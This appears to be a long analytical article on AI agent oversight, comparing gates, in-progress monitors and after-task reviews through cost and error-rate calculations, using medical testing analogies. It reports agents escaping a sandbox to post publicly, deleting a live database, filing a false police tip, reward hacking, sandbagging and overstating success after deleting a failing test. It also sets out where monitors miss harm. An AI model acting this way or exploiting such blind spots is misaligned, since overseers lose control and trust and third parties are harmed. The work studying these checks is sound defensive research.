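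Long tasks give an agent more chances to produce such combinations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that can work on its own for very long periods. The monitor examines the whole trajectory as it grows, looking for signs that the agent is getting around a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. If it finds any, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can inspect the agent's work and let it continue if the alarm was false.

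Pausing the agent is a suitable response when the problem lies in a sequence of actions. Denying only the latest action may leave the agent free to continue towards the same result, and ending the session would waste hours of work if the alarm was false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less often.

More history does not always improve a monitor's judgement. In one StepShield experiment, the language model's early intervention rate was 52% when it was given only the current step, 59% when it was also given the previous five steps, and 55% when it was given the whole history. Those trajectories were short and each had an identifiable first harmful step, so a longer history had little chance to help. The result is still a reason to test how much history a monitor needs before giving it the whole history.

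Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, tested how well language models track events that are far apart. They asked models whether event B had occurred at some point after event A, with gaps of 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps, and their accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. The strongest models handled this question well, but with more complicated rules they made more errors as the gap grew. Accuracy also fell when the models had to check up to 20 rules at once.

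The researchers therefore use a language model only to label what happens at each step, such as "payment confirmed" or "product shipped", and an ordinary program to keep track of the rules. After each step, the program rewrites a rule as whatever remains to be done. For example, once the agent has picked something up, the rule "pick it up and later put it down" becomes "put it down". The program doesn't need to reread the history, however long the gap between the two events.

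With this method, even small models matched or exceeded the strongest models working alone. The models working alone did not reliably improve when given a perfect list of events, so their main difficulty was following the order of events. If the labels are correct, the program never reports a violation that has not occurred. But somebody has to write the rule in advance. It is easy to write down a spending limit, but hard to list everything a user would object to when asking an agent to clean up old files.

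### Intervening before a predicted violation

Alamdari and colleagues also tried to stop violations before they happen. At each step, their monitor has the agent's model write several possible versions of the next three steps. It estimates the risk as the share of versions that break a rule:

predicted risk = versions that break a rule ÷ versions sampled

If the risk exceeds a cut-off, the monitor intervenes in one of three ways. It can sample five outputs and use the one with the fewest predicted violations. It can restate the relevant rule in the prompt and ask the model to check its work. Or it can take the next output from a copy of the model that has instructions to obey the rules but none to complete the task.

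The researchers tested these methods in a parcel delivery problem, a cooking game and a simulated science laboratory, with 40 runs for each combination. In every pairing of a model with an environment, at least one method reduced violations, and task performance did not fall significantly. This is encouraging, but the best method differed from case to case, so an operator who picks one in advance may do worse than with the best of the three.

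Prediction also takes a lot of computing. Sampling ten versions of the next three steps adds 30 steps for every real one, and gives only a rough estimate. If the true risk of a violation is 5%, all ten versions will obey the rules about 60% of the time, and the monitor will estimate the risk as zero. The sampled steps also lack real responses from the environment, so the monitor cannot predict a violation that depends on what the agent is about to discover.

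### The price of judging early

An early alarm can prevent more harm than a later one, but it rests on less evidence, as the hospital pharmacists' early checks did. A prediction is the extreme case, because the agent has not yet done anything wrong. If a monitor stops agents whenever it predicts a 30% risk, and its predictions are accurate, 70% of those stops will be unnecessary.

Checking repeatedly gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose an operator will accept a false stop in 5% of harmless tasks. A monitor that checks once, at the end, can have a false alarm rate of 5%. A monitor that checks after each of 200 steps can have a rate of only about 0.026% per check if its errors are independent. To achieve that, the operator has to raise the cut-off, so the monitor will catch less at each step. In practice, errors at neighbouring steps are probably correlated, so the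 cut-off doesn't have to rise as much.

The following figures, chosen only for illustration, compare one early check with one late check of 100,000 tasks, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Early check | Late check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 95% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Share of harm still preventable | 80% | 30% |
| Harm prevented, in harmful tasks | 48 | 28.5 |
| False stops | 4,995 | 999 |

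The early check prevents more harm, even though it misses far more harmful tasks. It also causes 3,996 more false stops, or about 205 for each extra harmful task's worth of damage it prevents. It is the better choice only if a harmful task does more than about 205 times as much damage as a false stop.

An operator can improve that balance without a better monitor by making each false stop less disruptive. Pausing a session keeps the work done so far, so a false alarm only delays the work until someone resumes it. That delay can still last a whole night if the user is asleep, so an operator of unattended agents would do better to send an early alarm to a second monitor before pausing anything.

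## OpenAI's internal monitoring: reviewing agents' work afterwards

A monitor that runs after an agent has finished can consider the whole task without delaying the work. Hospital pharmacists have the same advantages when they review a prescription on its third day. OpenAI uses this kind of monitor to review its employees' coding agents, on a far larger scale than any hospital.

OpenAI described the system in March 2026. A strong language model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each trajectory within about 30 minutes after it ended. The model received everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning, and sent the more serious cases to people. Over five months, it read tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity.

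The monitor covered 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. The remaining 0.1% came mainly from unusual or local set-ups. If agents misbehave more often in those set-ups, the unmonitored traffic accounts for more than 0.1% of the harm.

Some agents had tried to upload files to the public internet, and many of the problems came from agents that were too eager to get around a restriction in order to finish a task. OpenAI found no sabotage and no agent that seemed to be pursuing its own aims.

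The monitor raised few enough alerts for people to handle. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, it raised one moderate alert per 20,000 trajectories, or about seven a day. Even if every moderate alert was wrong, the false alarm rate at that severity would be only 0.005%.

### Thirty minutes after the end of the task

A review within 30 minutes of completion can still come long after the harm. If a harmful action is equally likely at any moment of a task, it happens on average halfway through, so:

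average delay = half the length of the task + 30 minutes

| Length of task | Average delay before the review is done |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 8 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 7 days | 3.5 days |

OpenAI ran into this problem in mid-2026, when employees began using a model that can work alone for very long periods. One of its tasks was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. According to OpenAI, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. But the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model did so after spending about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record-breaking entries cite the method it disclosed.

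A monitor that checked the agent during that hour could have prevented the disclosure. A review after the task could have shortened the time the post was public, but the contestants would still have known what it said.

OpenAI suspended access to the model and added the trajectory monitor described in the previous section. To test the new safeguards, the company reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be minor. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the agent was allowed to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating was partly luck. The model also did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the reruns, so the comparison is rough.

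### Four automated layers, then people

By October, OpenAI was using several kinds of monitor together. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, numbered from 0 to 3: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond, and the stated purpose is to let them intervene before an incident escalates.

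The probes are the layer best suited to acting during the work, because they can score a command while the model is still writing it. A model-based reviewer can run during the work or afterwards. OpenAI's March reviewer read finished trajectories, while the July monitor reads unfinished ones. An investigation takes longer, so it can prevent harm in the same session only if the session is still running when the alarm comes or has been paused.

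The numbering suggests a cascade. Let c₀ to c₃ be the cost of examining one trajectory at each layer, and p₀ to p₂ the share that each of the first three passes on. Then:

average cost per trajectory = c₀ + p₀c₁ + p₀p₁c₂ + p₀p₁p₂c₃

The last term can be large even though few trajectories reach it. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a large group of OpenAI's agents. Its work gives an idea of what a thorough investigation costs. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. They spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to read the material, or about $300 per transcript.

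The next table applies the formula to a million trajectories. The $300 cost comes from METR's investigation. The other costs and all the shares are illustrative assumptions, not OpenAI's figures.

| Layer | Trajectories examined | Cost of each | Total cost | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 1,000,000 | $0.001 | $1,000 | 5% |
| Model-based reviewer | 50,000 | $0.10 | $5,000 | 2% |
| Investigative agent | 1,000 | $5 | $5,000 | 10% |
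| Automated investigation | 100 | $300 | $30,000 | 20% |
| People | 20 | | | |

The automated layers cost $41,000, or about four cents per trajectory. Having the model-based reviewer read all million trajectories would alone cost $100,000. Nearly three-quarters of the $41,000 pays for the 100 full investigations. If the investigative agent sent 20% of its cases for full investigation instead of 10%, the total would rise to $71,000, whereas doubling the cost of the probes would add only $1,000. An operator who wants to save money should start by reducing the false alarms that reach the most expensive layer.

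Each layer also misses some harmful cases. If each of the four layers forwards 95% of the harmful trajectories that reach it, people learn of only 81%. The first layer's misses may matter most. In March, a strong model read nearly every trajectory. If the reviewer now reads only what the probes select, no later layer can catch what the probes miss, just as no further test follows a negative HIV screening test. This could be a problem in long tasks, because Google's probe was weakest on conversations that turned harmful gradually.

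### How well models audit finished work

METR's investigators warned that their AI assistants may have made mistakes that nobody caught. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. An auditor that accepts an agent's own explanation will tend to miss cases where the agent wrongly justified doing something it should not have done. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from its gate's input for a similar reason.

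However, removing the agent's reasoning from an audit can make some bad behaviour harder to detect. In earlier work, METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of agent transcripts that people reviewed and labelled, and tested how well models could find the bad ones. The two main kinds of bad behaviour were reward hacking and sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it is able to do. Access to the agent's reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking, because the cheating shows up in the code the agent produces. It was essential for detecting sandbagging, because an agent that deliberately does badly can leave behind work that looks like an honest failure.

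METR's best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs when the cut-off was set to flag 5% of harmless ones. If we pick one reward-hacking run and one normal run at random, the best monitor gives the reward-hacking run the higher score 96% of the time. For sandbagging, the figure is 91%.

Hall and Thompson reran these tests in October 2026 with two of METR's original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added transcripts of agents behaving riskily while working for real users. At the same 5% false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports that GPT-5 detected 98% of the reward hacking and that detection of sandbagging ranged from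 71% to 81%.

The sandbagging figures are less reliable as a guide to real agents. Researchers produced most of those cases by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instructions from its reasoning. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might write about it differently in its reasoning, or not at all. METR also cautions that MALT contains few natural examples of bad behaviour and that these examples lack variety.

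Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson think a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Operators need a rule for such refusals. Claude Code's gate treats a refusal as a block, which is safe but disruptive. But in a review of finished work, a refusal that nobody notices would leave the trajectory unread.

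### The work that alarms create

A 5% false alarm rate is tolerable in a test with a few thousand transcripts. In practice, how much work it creates for people depends on how often agents misbehave. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of getting around monitoring and of overstating success, each in about 2% of sessions. In one example of overstating success, an agent announced that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not get to work.

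The table shows what an auditor that performed as GPT-5 did would produce from 100,000 trajectories at that rate and two others, assuming a person spends ten minutes on each alarm.

| Share of trajectories that are bad | Bad ones caught | False alarms | Predictive value | Reviewing time | Time per bad one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% | 2,383 hours | 15 minutes |
| 2% | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% | 1,143 hours | 35 minutes |
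| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 849 hours | 8.7 hours |

OpenTools gives the study's own ratio as 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a predictive value of 40%. At a false alarm rate of 5%, that would mean 3% to 4% of trajectories contained bad behaviour.

At OpenAI's scale, the same auditor would be unusable by itself. It would raise about a million false alarms across 20 million trajectories in five months, or some 6,700 a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 200 people working full time. OpenAI gets seven moderate alerts a day, which requires a false alarm rate about a thousand times lower. A monitor can achieve that with a much stricter cut-off, more layers or a narrower definition of what deserves an alert, but each of these makes it miss more bad behaviour.

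Hall and Thompson reach a similar conclusion. They consider the auditors they tested unsuitable where people need to catch nearly every bad case, but extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. An estimate is easier because it does not require anyone to know which alarms are false, only how many there are likely to be. If b is the share of bad trajectories and F the false alarm rate, the auditor flags a share

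flagged = sensitivity × b + F × (1 − b)

and solving for b gives

b = (flagged − F) ÷ (sensitivity − F)

Suppose the auditor flags 6.86% of trajectories. With a sensitivity of 98% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the formula gives a bad share of 2%, without anyone reading a transcript. But the answer depends on knowing the false alarm rate accurately. If the true rate were 4%, the bad share would be 3%, and if it were 6%, the bad share would be under 1%. For behaviour that occurs in 1 trajectory in 1,000, an error of that size would be far larger than the share being estimated. The method therefore suits common faults such as overstated success better than rare disasters.

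### Misses that nobody looks for

If the 2% rate that Zhang found for one behaviour applied to 20 million trajectories, there would be 400,000 severe cases, 400 times the number of OpenAI's moderate alerts. This does not show that OpenAI's monitor missed anything, because the agents, users and definitions differ. The number of alerts can't show whether the monitor missed cases either, because it contains no information about the trajectories that raised no alert.

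Doctors call this problem verification bias. It arises when they give a definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. Suppose 1,000 patients take a stress test for heart disease, and 100 of them have the disease. The test is positive for 70 of those 100 and for 180 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors then send everyone with a positive result, but only one in ten of those with a negative result, for catheterisation, which settles the diagnosis.

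| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, catheterised | 70 | 180 |
| Negative, catheterised | 3 | 72 |
| Negative, not catheterised | 27 | 648 |

The hospital's records contain only the first two rows. In those records, the stress test caught 70 of 73 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 96%, and cleared 72 of 252 healthy ones, a specificity of 29%. The true sensitivity is 70% and the true specificity is 80%, so the records make the test look far better at finding disease than it is and far worse at clearing healthy people.

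If the doctors chose the one in ten at random, each patient in the second row represents ten. Multiplying that row by ten turns the 3 into 30 and the 72 into 720, which restores the true figures. If the doctors instead chose the patients who looked most ill, multiplying by ten would exaggerate the number of misses.

This bias can be extreme in agent monitoring. If people review only the trajectories that the monitor flags, the only harmful ones they know about are those it caught, so its sensitivity appears to be 100% no matter how many it misses.

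Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 trajectories and flags 1,000, and people find that 80 of those are harmful. The operator then has people read a random sample of the 99,000 unflagged trajectories.

| Unflagged trajectories read | Harmful ones found | Estimated misses | Estimated sensitivity | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Unknown | Unknown | |
| 2,000 | 1 | About 50 | 62% | 22% to 98% |
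| 20,000 | 10 | About 50 | 62% | 47% to 77% |

In the second row, one harmful trajectory in 2,000 implies about 50 in 99,000. Adding the 80 known cases gives about 130, of which the monitor caught 62%. The range is wide because the estimate rests on one case. The larger sample narrows the range, but reviewing it at ten minutes per trajectory would take over 3,300 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000 alarms.

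An operator can find more misses with the same amount of reading by sampling more heavily from trajectories that scored just below the cut-off. Suppose 4,000 of the unflagged trajectories scored just below it and the other 95,000 scored low. People read 1,000 from each group and find ten harmful ones in the first and none in the second. Finding ten in the first group suggests about 40 misses in that group. Finding none in the second suggests that misses are rare there, but is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or 285 misses among the 95,000. Sampling near the cut-off also helps the operator decide where to set it, but it cannot rule out a kind of harm to which the monitor gives low scores.

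A second model could read the sample, with people checking only what it flags. This is much cheaper, but any harm that both models miss stays hidden, and models from the same company may miss the same things. Hall and Thompson are starting to study whether a model is too lenient towards others from its own company. According to a researcher who works on OpenAI's system, the company runs several different monitors on each trajectory, including older models. That should reduce the number of shared misses, but testing is needed to find out by how much.

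Employee reports can also reveal cases the monitor missed, because they do not depend on the monitor. In March, OpenAI said its monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, as well as others they had not noticed. If employees had reported 20 cases, catching all of them would suggest a sensitivity of at least 86% for cases of that kind. But employees report problems they can see, such as a missing file or a strange message, and these may also be the easiest for a monitor to catch.

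OpenAI now evaluates its monitoring with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the monitors) and audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents, like employees' reports and the July reruns, cover only what somebody noticed. Simulated attacks avoid this limitation, but only for kinds of harm that somebody has thought of. An audit of current traffic can reveal unexpected misses in real work, provided it includes a random sample of trajectories that no layer flagged.

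### Nine seconds and ten weeks

Two incidents from 2026 show that a delayed review can affect the harm more in some cases than in others. In April, the coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. If a monitor like OpenAI's had been in place and the task had ended with the deletion, the review could have finished up to half an hour later.

Only a gate could have prevented the deletion, and only if it covered web requests. Even then, it might have let the deletion through, because auto mode's classifier misses some overeager actions and some clearly dangerous commands, and the deletion had features of both.

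A review afterwards could not have prevented the deletion. If Railway's 48-hour recovery period had already existed, someone who received an alert after half an hour could have avoided most of the 30-hour outage. But a company whose product has stopped working will probably learn of the problem from its customers before a monitor reports it.

The second incident gave no such sign. In July, during Anthropic's own testing or internal use, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Nobody at Anthropic detected it for about ten weeks. The company disclosed the case in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions on real websites. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and that the police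 called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

A gate could also have stopped the tip, and it would have needed much less judgement than at PocketOS. An agent being tested rarely has a good reason to submit a form to a public authority, so a fixed rule against sending anything to outside websites would have been enough. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

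An after-the-fact review would also have worked well here, if it had recognised the problem. A tip does little harm until somebody acts on it. If Anthropic had learned of the tip within an hour, or even the next morning, it could have asked the police to discard it before an investigator spent time on it. After ten weeks, a more convincing tip could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person.

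We can express the difference between the incidents with the recoverable share. Suppose it starts at 100% and halves every h hours, and that a review finishes T hours after the action. If all harms are equal in size, the share of harm that the review prevents is:

sensitivity of the review × 2^(−T ÷ h)

If a gate catches 83% of harmful actions and a review catches 95% because it has more information, the review prevents more harm only if its delay, T, is less than about a fifth of h, the time the recoverable share takes to halve. A review that finishes after 30 minutes prevents more harm than the gate if the recoverable share takes more than about 2.6 hours to halve. That is plausible for a tip waiting in a queue, but impossible for a deletion that nobody can undo. With a delay of ten weeks, the recoverable share would have to take almost a year to halve.

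## What the cases share, and how to combine checks

With both hospital tests and AI monitors, a later check can use more information but can prevent less of the harm. The table compares the main figures from the cases.

| Check | When it acts | Delay | Running cost | Misses | False alarms | Can the harm still be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV laboratory sequence | Before diagnosis | None for the 99% who screen negative | A second test for 0.8% of samples | Close to 0% after 45 days | 0.16% on the first test | Wrong treatment can stop; an onward infection is permanent |
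| Lung clots, YEARS rule | Usually before treatment | A blood test, then a scan for some | A scan for 52% of patients | About 1.5% of clots | 60–65% on the blood test, 2–11% on the scan | Not if the patient dies |
| Antibiotic approval | Before the first dose | Until an approver answers | An approver on call | 34% of treatment unsuitable on day 1 | Not measured | Yes, almost entirely |
| Antibiotic review | Day 2 or 3 | None | Staff time for each case | 36% of treatment unsuitable on day 3 | Not measured | Remaining doses only |
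| Claude Code's auto mode | Before a command | Up to a few seconds | Reasoning on 9% of checks | 17% of real overeager actions | 0.4% of actions | Nothing has happened yet |
| Codex's Auto-review | Before an action leaves the sandbox | Not published | Review of 7% of actions | 10% of synthetic overeager actions | At most about 1% of reviewed actions | Nothing has happened yet |
| Person at a prompt | Before a command | About 8 seconds | The user's attention | 86% of clearly dangerous commands | Not measured | Nothing has happened yet |
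| Probe, then classifier | While the model writes | Almost none | About 1% of the model's computing | 1.4%, probe alone | About 0.05% of traffic at most | Not for text already sent |
| Language model checking each step | During a task | One check per step | $0.30 per 1,000 steps | 15% not caught in time | 5.6% of harmless tasks | Later steps only |
| Model reviewing finished work | After a task | 30 minutes at OpenAI | Up to about $300 per transcript | 2% of reward hacking, about 20% of sandbagging | 5% of harmless transcripts | Only what is still recoverable |

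The false alarm rates can't be compared directly, because auto mode's 0.4% is per action and the step-by-step monitor's 5.6% is per task. If errors were independent, auto mode would wrongly block at least one action in more than half of harmless tasks with 200 checked actions each. The antibiotic rows give the share of treatment that was still unsuitable under each method, which is not a true miss rate.

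In four of the rows (HIV, lung clots, auto mode and the probe with its classifier), a quick first check clears many cases and a second one removes false alarms. Nobody rechecks the cases the first check cleared. A review of finished work can recheck them, which is the main reason to have one even where a gate exists.

### When a gate beats a later review

Let π be the base rate, L the loss from a harmful action that nobody stops or reverses, and r the recoverable share. A gate prevents the whole loss from each harmful action it catches, and a review prevents only the recoverable part. The expected loss per action is therefore:

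gate only: πL × (1 − Se_gate)

review only: πL × (1 − r × Se_review)

Subtracting the first from the second shows how much more harm the gate prevents. The gate is the better choice if:

extra cost of the gate per action < πL × (Se_gate − r × Se_review)

The extra cost includes computing, delay and wrong blocks, minus whatever the review would have cost.

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and the loss is $10,000, so πL is $10. The gate catches 83% of harmful actions, the same share of real overeager actions that auto mode caught, and the review catches 95%.

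| Share of the harm a review can still undo | Extra harm the gate prevents, per action |
|---|---|
| None | $8.30 |
| 50% | $3.55 |
| 75% | $1.18 |
| 90% | −$0.25 |

If a review can undo more than 87% of the harm, it beats the gate even when the gate is free. Below that, the gate's cost matters. The gate costs roughly 18 cents per action: 1 cent for the model, 9 cents for a developer on $100 an hour who waits 3.3 seconds, and 8 cents for wrong blocks, if each wastes 12 minutes. That is 16 cents more than a review that costs 2 cents per action, which lowers the break-even point only from 87% to 86%. The extra cost would matter much more if harm were rarer. At 1 harmful action in 100,000, πL is 10 cents, so the gate would not be worth an extra 16 cents even if the harm were completely irreversible.

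An operator could use Anthropic's harm scale to help estimate L and r. A score of 0 is a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. In one example from the upper end, auto mode blocked an action by Claude during a long session inside Anthropic. Claude had tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of chips. If a review had caught this half an hour later, Anthropic could have restarted the jobs but not recovered all the lost work.

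The formula also fits an in-progress check if r is the share of the harm still to come. Felicia and colleagues give the example of an alarm at step 4 of 20 that prevents 80% of the harmful actions downstream. A monitor that caught 95% of harmful tasks that early would prevent 76% of the harm, a little less than the gate would.

This calculation can be applied to antibiotics too. In the North Carolina trial, pharmacists judged 20% of drugs inappropriate just after the first dose, and doctors followed 64% of the advice in full. At 72 hours the figures were 41% and 54%, and four-sevenths of a seven-day course could still be prevented. The early check therefore prevents about 13% of treatment (0.20 × 0.64), and so does the late one (0.41 × 0.54 × 4/7). This estimate is crude, because some of the advice concerned doses and because courses vary in length, but it agrees with the trial's finding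 that antibiotic use was almost identical in the two periods.

The gate's sensitivity can be lower than 83% for two reasons. First, some harmful actions may never reach it. If only 64% do, as the test with vague requests by Ji and colleagues implied, its sensitivity falls to 53%, and a review does better once 56% of the harm is recoverable. Second, the requests may be unclear. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* (besthub.dev) reports that the gate stopped 27 of 142 harmful actions and 22 of 111 harmless ones in the same test. With those rates and the costs assumed here, the gate would prevent $1.90 of harm per action and waste about $4 of time. An operator whose users give vague instructions may gain more from asking them to state their limits than from any change to the gate.

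### What a review adds to a gate

With both checks in place, harm gets through only if the gate misses it. That leaves πL × (1 − Se_gate). The review then catches a share s of these misses and undoes a share r of the harm they do. So:

loss with both = πL × (1 − Se_gate) × (1 − r × s)

s equals the review's ordinary sensitivity if the two checks' errors are independent, and is lower if they tend to miss the same actions. With the modest correlation of 0.2 used earlier, a review with 95% sensitivity would catch only 85% of the actions that a gate with 83% sensitivity misses. The next table uses the 85% figure.

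| Loss left per action | Nothing recoverable | 50% recoverable | 90% recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Review only | $10.00 | $5.25 | $1.45 |
| Gate only | $1.70 | $1.70 | $1.70 |
| Both | $1.70 | $0.98 | $0.40 |

In the last column, the gate and the review are almost equally good alone, but using both leaves less than a third of the harm that remains with either one. An operator may do better to use both than to choose between them when the burden of running both is small compared with the harm.

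The review's overall score is a poor guide to how much it will add. A blocked action does no harm, so a review that would also have caught it prevents nothing. Yet those easy cases dominate the overall score. If a is the share the review catches among actions that the gate also catches, then:

overall sensitivity = Se_gate × a + (1 − Se_gate) × s

| | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Share caught of what the gate also catches (a) | 100% | 80% |
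| Share caught of what the gate misses (s) | 70% | 95% |
| Overall sensitivity | 95% | 83% |
| Loss left per action, with the gate, 90% recoverable | $0.63 | $0.25 |

A buyer comparing overall scores would choose Review A, which leaves two and a half times as much harm. A review that scored 83% overall could in principle catch everything the gate missed, or none of it.

A high s is more likely if the review has information that the gate lacks. Auto mode's classifier reads neither the agent's reasoning nor the results of its commands. Anthropic points out that a monitor that reads reasoning would complement it, because it could catch an agent whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals the problem. The classifier, in turn, could catch an agent that takes a dangerous action without writing anything suspicious. A reviewer with the results of commands could also tell whether the agent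 had looked up the job it cancelled or guessed. Running the same classifier again on the same input at the end of the day would produce a much lower s.

To measure s, an operator needs harmful actions that the gate is known to have missed, and few operators have many. Anthropic's test on real overeager actions had nine. If a review caught seven of those nine, s could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%.

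### One design with all three placements

These pieces can be combined into one system, and the companies' own systems resemble it. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a combination of sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

Rules allow harmless and easily reversed actions, such as reading files or making edits that version control can restore, to run without a check. Actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or sending it out, go through a two-stage gate like auto mode's. During long tasks, a monitor also follows the whole trajectory and can pause the task. A model reviews every finished task, and people read the ones it flags and a random sample of the rest.

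Delegation needs its own check. When an agent hands part of a task to a second agent, its instructions appear where a user's request normally would, so a monitor that watches only the second agent would treat everything in them as authorised. Anthropic runs auto mode's classifier when the work is handed over, while the classifier can still compare the instructions with what the user asked for, and again when the results come back. If the classifier flags the results, auto mode keeps them and adds a warning.

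To see what each check contributes, suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions across 2,000 tasks, 200 of which are long. As before, 100 of the actions are harmful, but now they fall into three kinds. All figures are illustrative.

| Kind of harm | Harmful actions | Loss if nobody intervenes | Share a review can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions that are hard to undo | 60 | $600,000 | 10% |
| Harm that builds up over a long task | 20 | $200,000 | 50% |
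| Edits that version control can reverse | 20 | $40,000 | 90% |

The gate examines 10,000 actions, including all 60 of the first kind, and catches 83% of those 60. The in-progress check prevents 60% of the harm that builds up. It would do so if it caught 85% of the cases while about 70% of the harm was still to come. The review catches 95% of harm that no earlier check has examined and 85% of harm that an earlier check has missed.

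| Checks in use | Harm left |
|---|---|
| None | $840,000 |
| Review only | $654,000 |
| Gate only | $342,000 |
| Gate and review | $204,000 |
| Gate, in-progress check and review | $145,000 |

At 18 cents per action, the gate costs about $1,800. Extending it to the other 90,000 actions would cost another $16,000 and prevent only about $4,000 of harm, which is the argument for using free rules. The in-progress check costs about $1,100, nearly all from about 11 false stops at $100 each. The review costs about $1,900, mostly to pay people to spend ten minutes on each of its 100 false alarms. Reading a random sample of 100 unflagged tasks costs about $1,700 more.

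The in-progress check could become much more expensive if it rereads the whole history every time. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) cites data that attribute about 85% of a typical agent session's cost to input, the text the model reads. If every step adds the same amount of text, a monitor that rereads everything after each of n steps processes (n + 1) ÷ 2 times as much text as a single review at the end, or about 150 times as much for a 300-step task. Checking every 20 steps reduces this to 8 times as much, but a harmful sequence can then run for up to 20 steps before anyone can notice. Storing and reusing earlier computation, as auto mode's second stage does, also lowers the cost.

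The random sample is meant to reveal what the other checks miss, and it prevents almost no harm directly. If people find nothing harmful in 100 sampled tasks, the true rate among unflagged tasks could still be as high as 3%. An operator therefore has to keep sampling for months and add up the results, and restart the count after a major change to the agent or its work.

### Changing one assumption at a time

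The next table changes one figure in the design and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Harm left |
|---|---|
| None | $145,000 |
| The gate catches 19%, as with vague requests | $496,000 |
| 36% of the hard-to-undo harmful actions skip the gate under free rules | $307,000 |
| The review comes so late that the recoverable shares halve | $184,000 |
| The in-progress check prevents 30% of the harm that builds up | $180,000 |
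| The review catches 50% of what earlier checks missed | $163,000 |
| A review can undo 90% of the first kind of harm | $76,000 |

The gate's sensitivity and coverage have the largest effects because most of the potential loss comes from actions that are hard to undo, and better reviewing does little to reduce that loss. Making those actions reversible, as Railway did when it delayed deletions by 48 hours, nearly halves the remaining harm without improving any monitor. It also makes the review's quality (s) matter more. When 90% of the harm from these actions is recoverable, a fall in s from 85% to 50% raises the remaining harm from $76,000 to $122,000.

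Each check's value is proportional to the base rate of harmful actions. If harmful actions were about 40 times rarer, the review would no longer prevent enough harm to be worth running. The same would be true of the in-progress check if they were about 50 times rarer, and of the gate if they were about 250 times rarer. Dropping the review for that reason would be risky, though, because the operator also learns from it that harmful actions are rare.

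The stakes can change the number of stages as well as their placement. Böttcher and Felder calculated the best combination of three tests for bowel cancer in people with a 2% chance of having it: a stool test for blood, a stool test that also looks for DNA markers, and colonoscopy. They assumed that the tests' errors were independent and compared the benefit of treating a sick person with the harm of treating a healthy one.

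| Benefit of treatment, relative to its harm | Best rule | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2.33 | All three must be positive | 61% |
| 2.33 to 20 | Both stool tests must be positive | 68% |
| More than 20 | The blood test alone | 73% |

The worse a missed cancer is relative to needless treatment, the fewer confirmations the best rule requires. The same is true of checks at the gate. If a wrong block costs $20, the limit of about 780 to 1 calculated earlier for auto mode's reasoning stage works out to $15,600 in damage. The fast filter's alarm alone should be enough to block any action that could do more damage than that.

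### Where the medical comparison fails

An HIV infection doesn't change in response to a positive test, but an agent can respond to a denial by trying something else. The gate's effective sensitivity is then its chance of catching every attempt. If it has an 83% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it catches two in a row 69% of the time and three in a row 57% of the time. With 57% instead of 83% in the formula, a review becomes the better choice once 60% of the harm is recoverable, rather than 87%.

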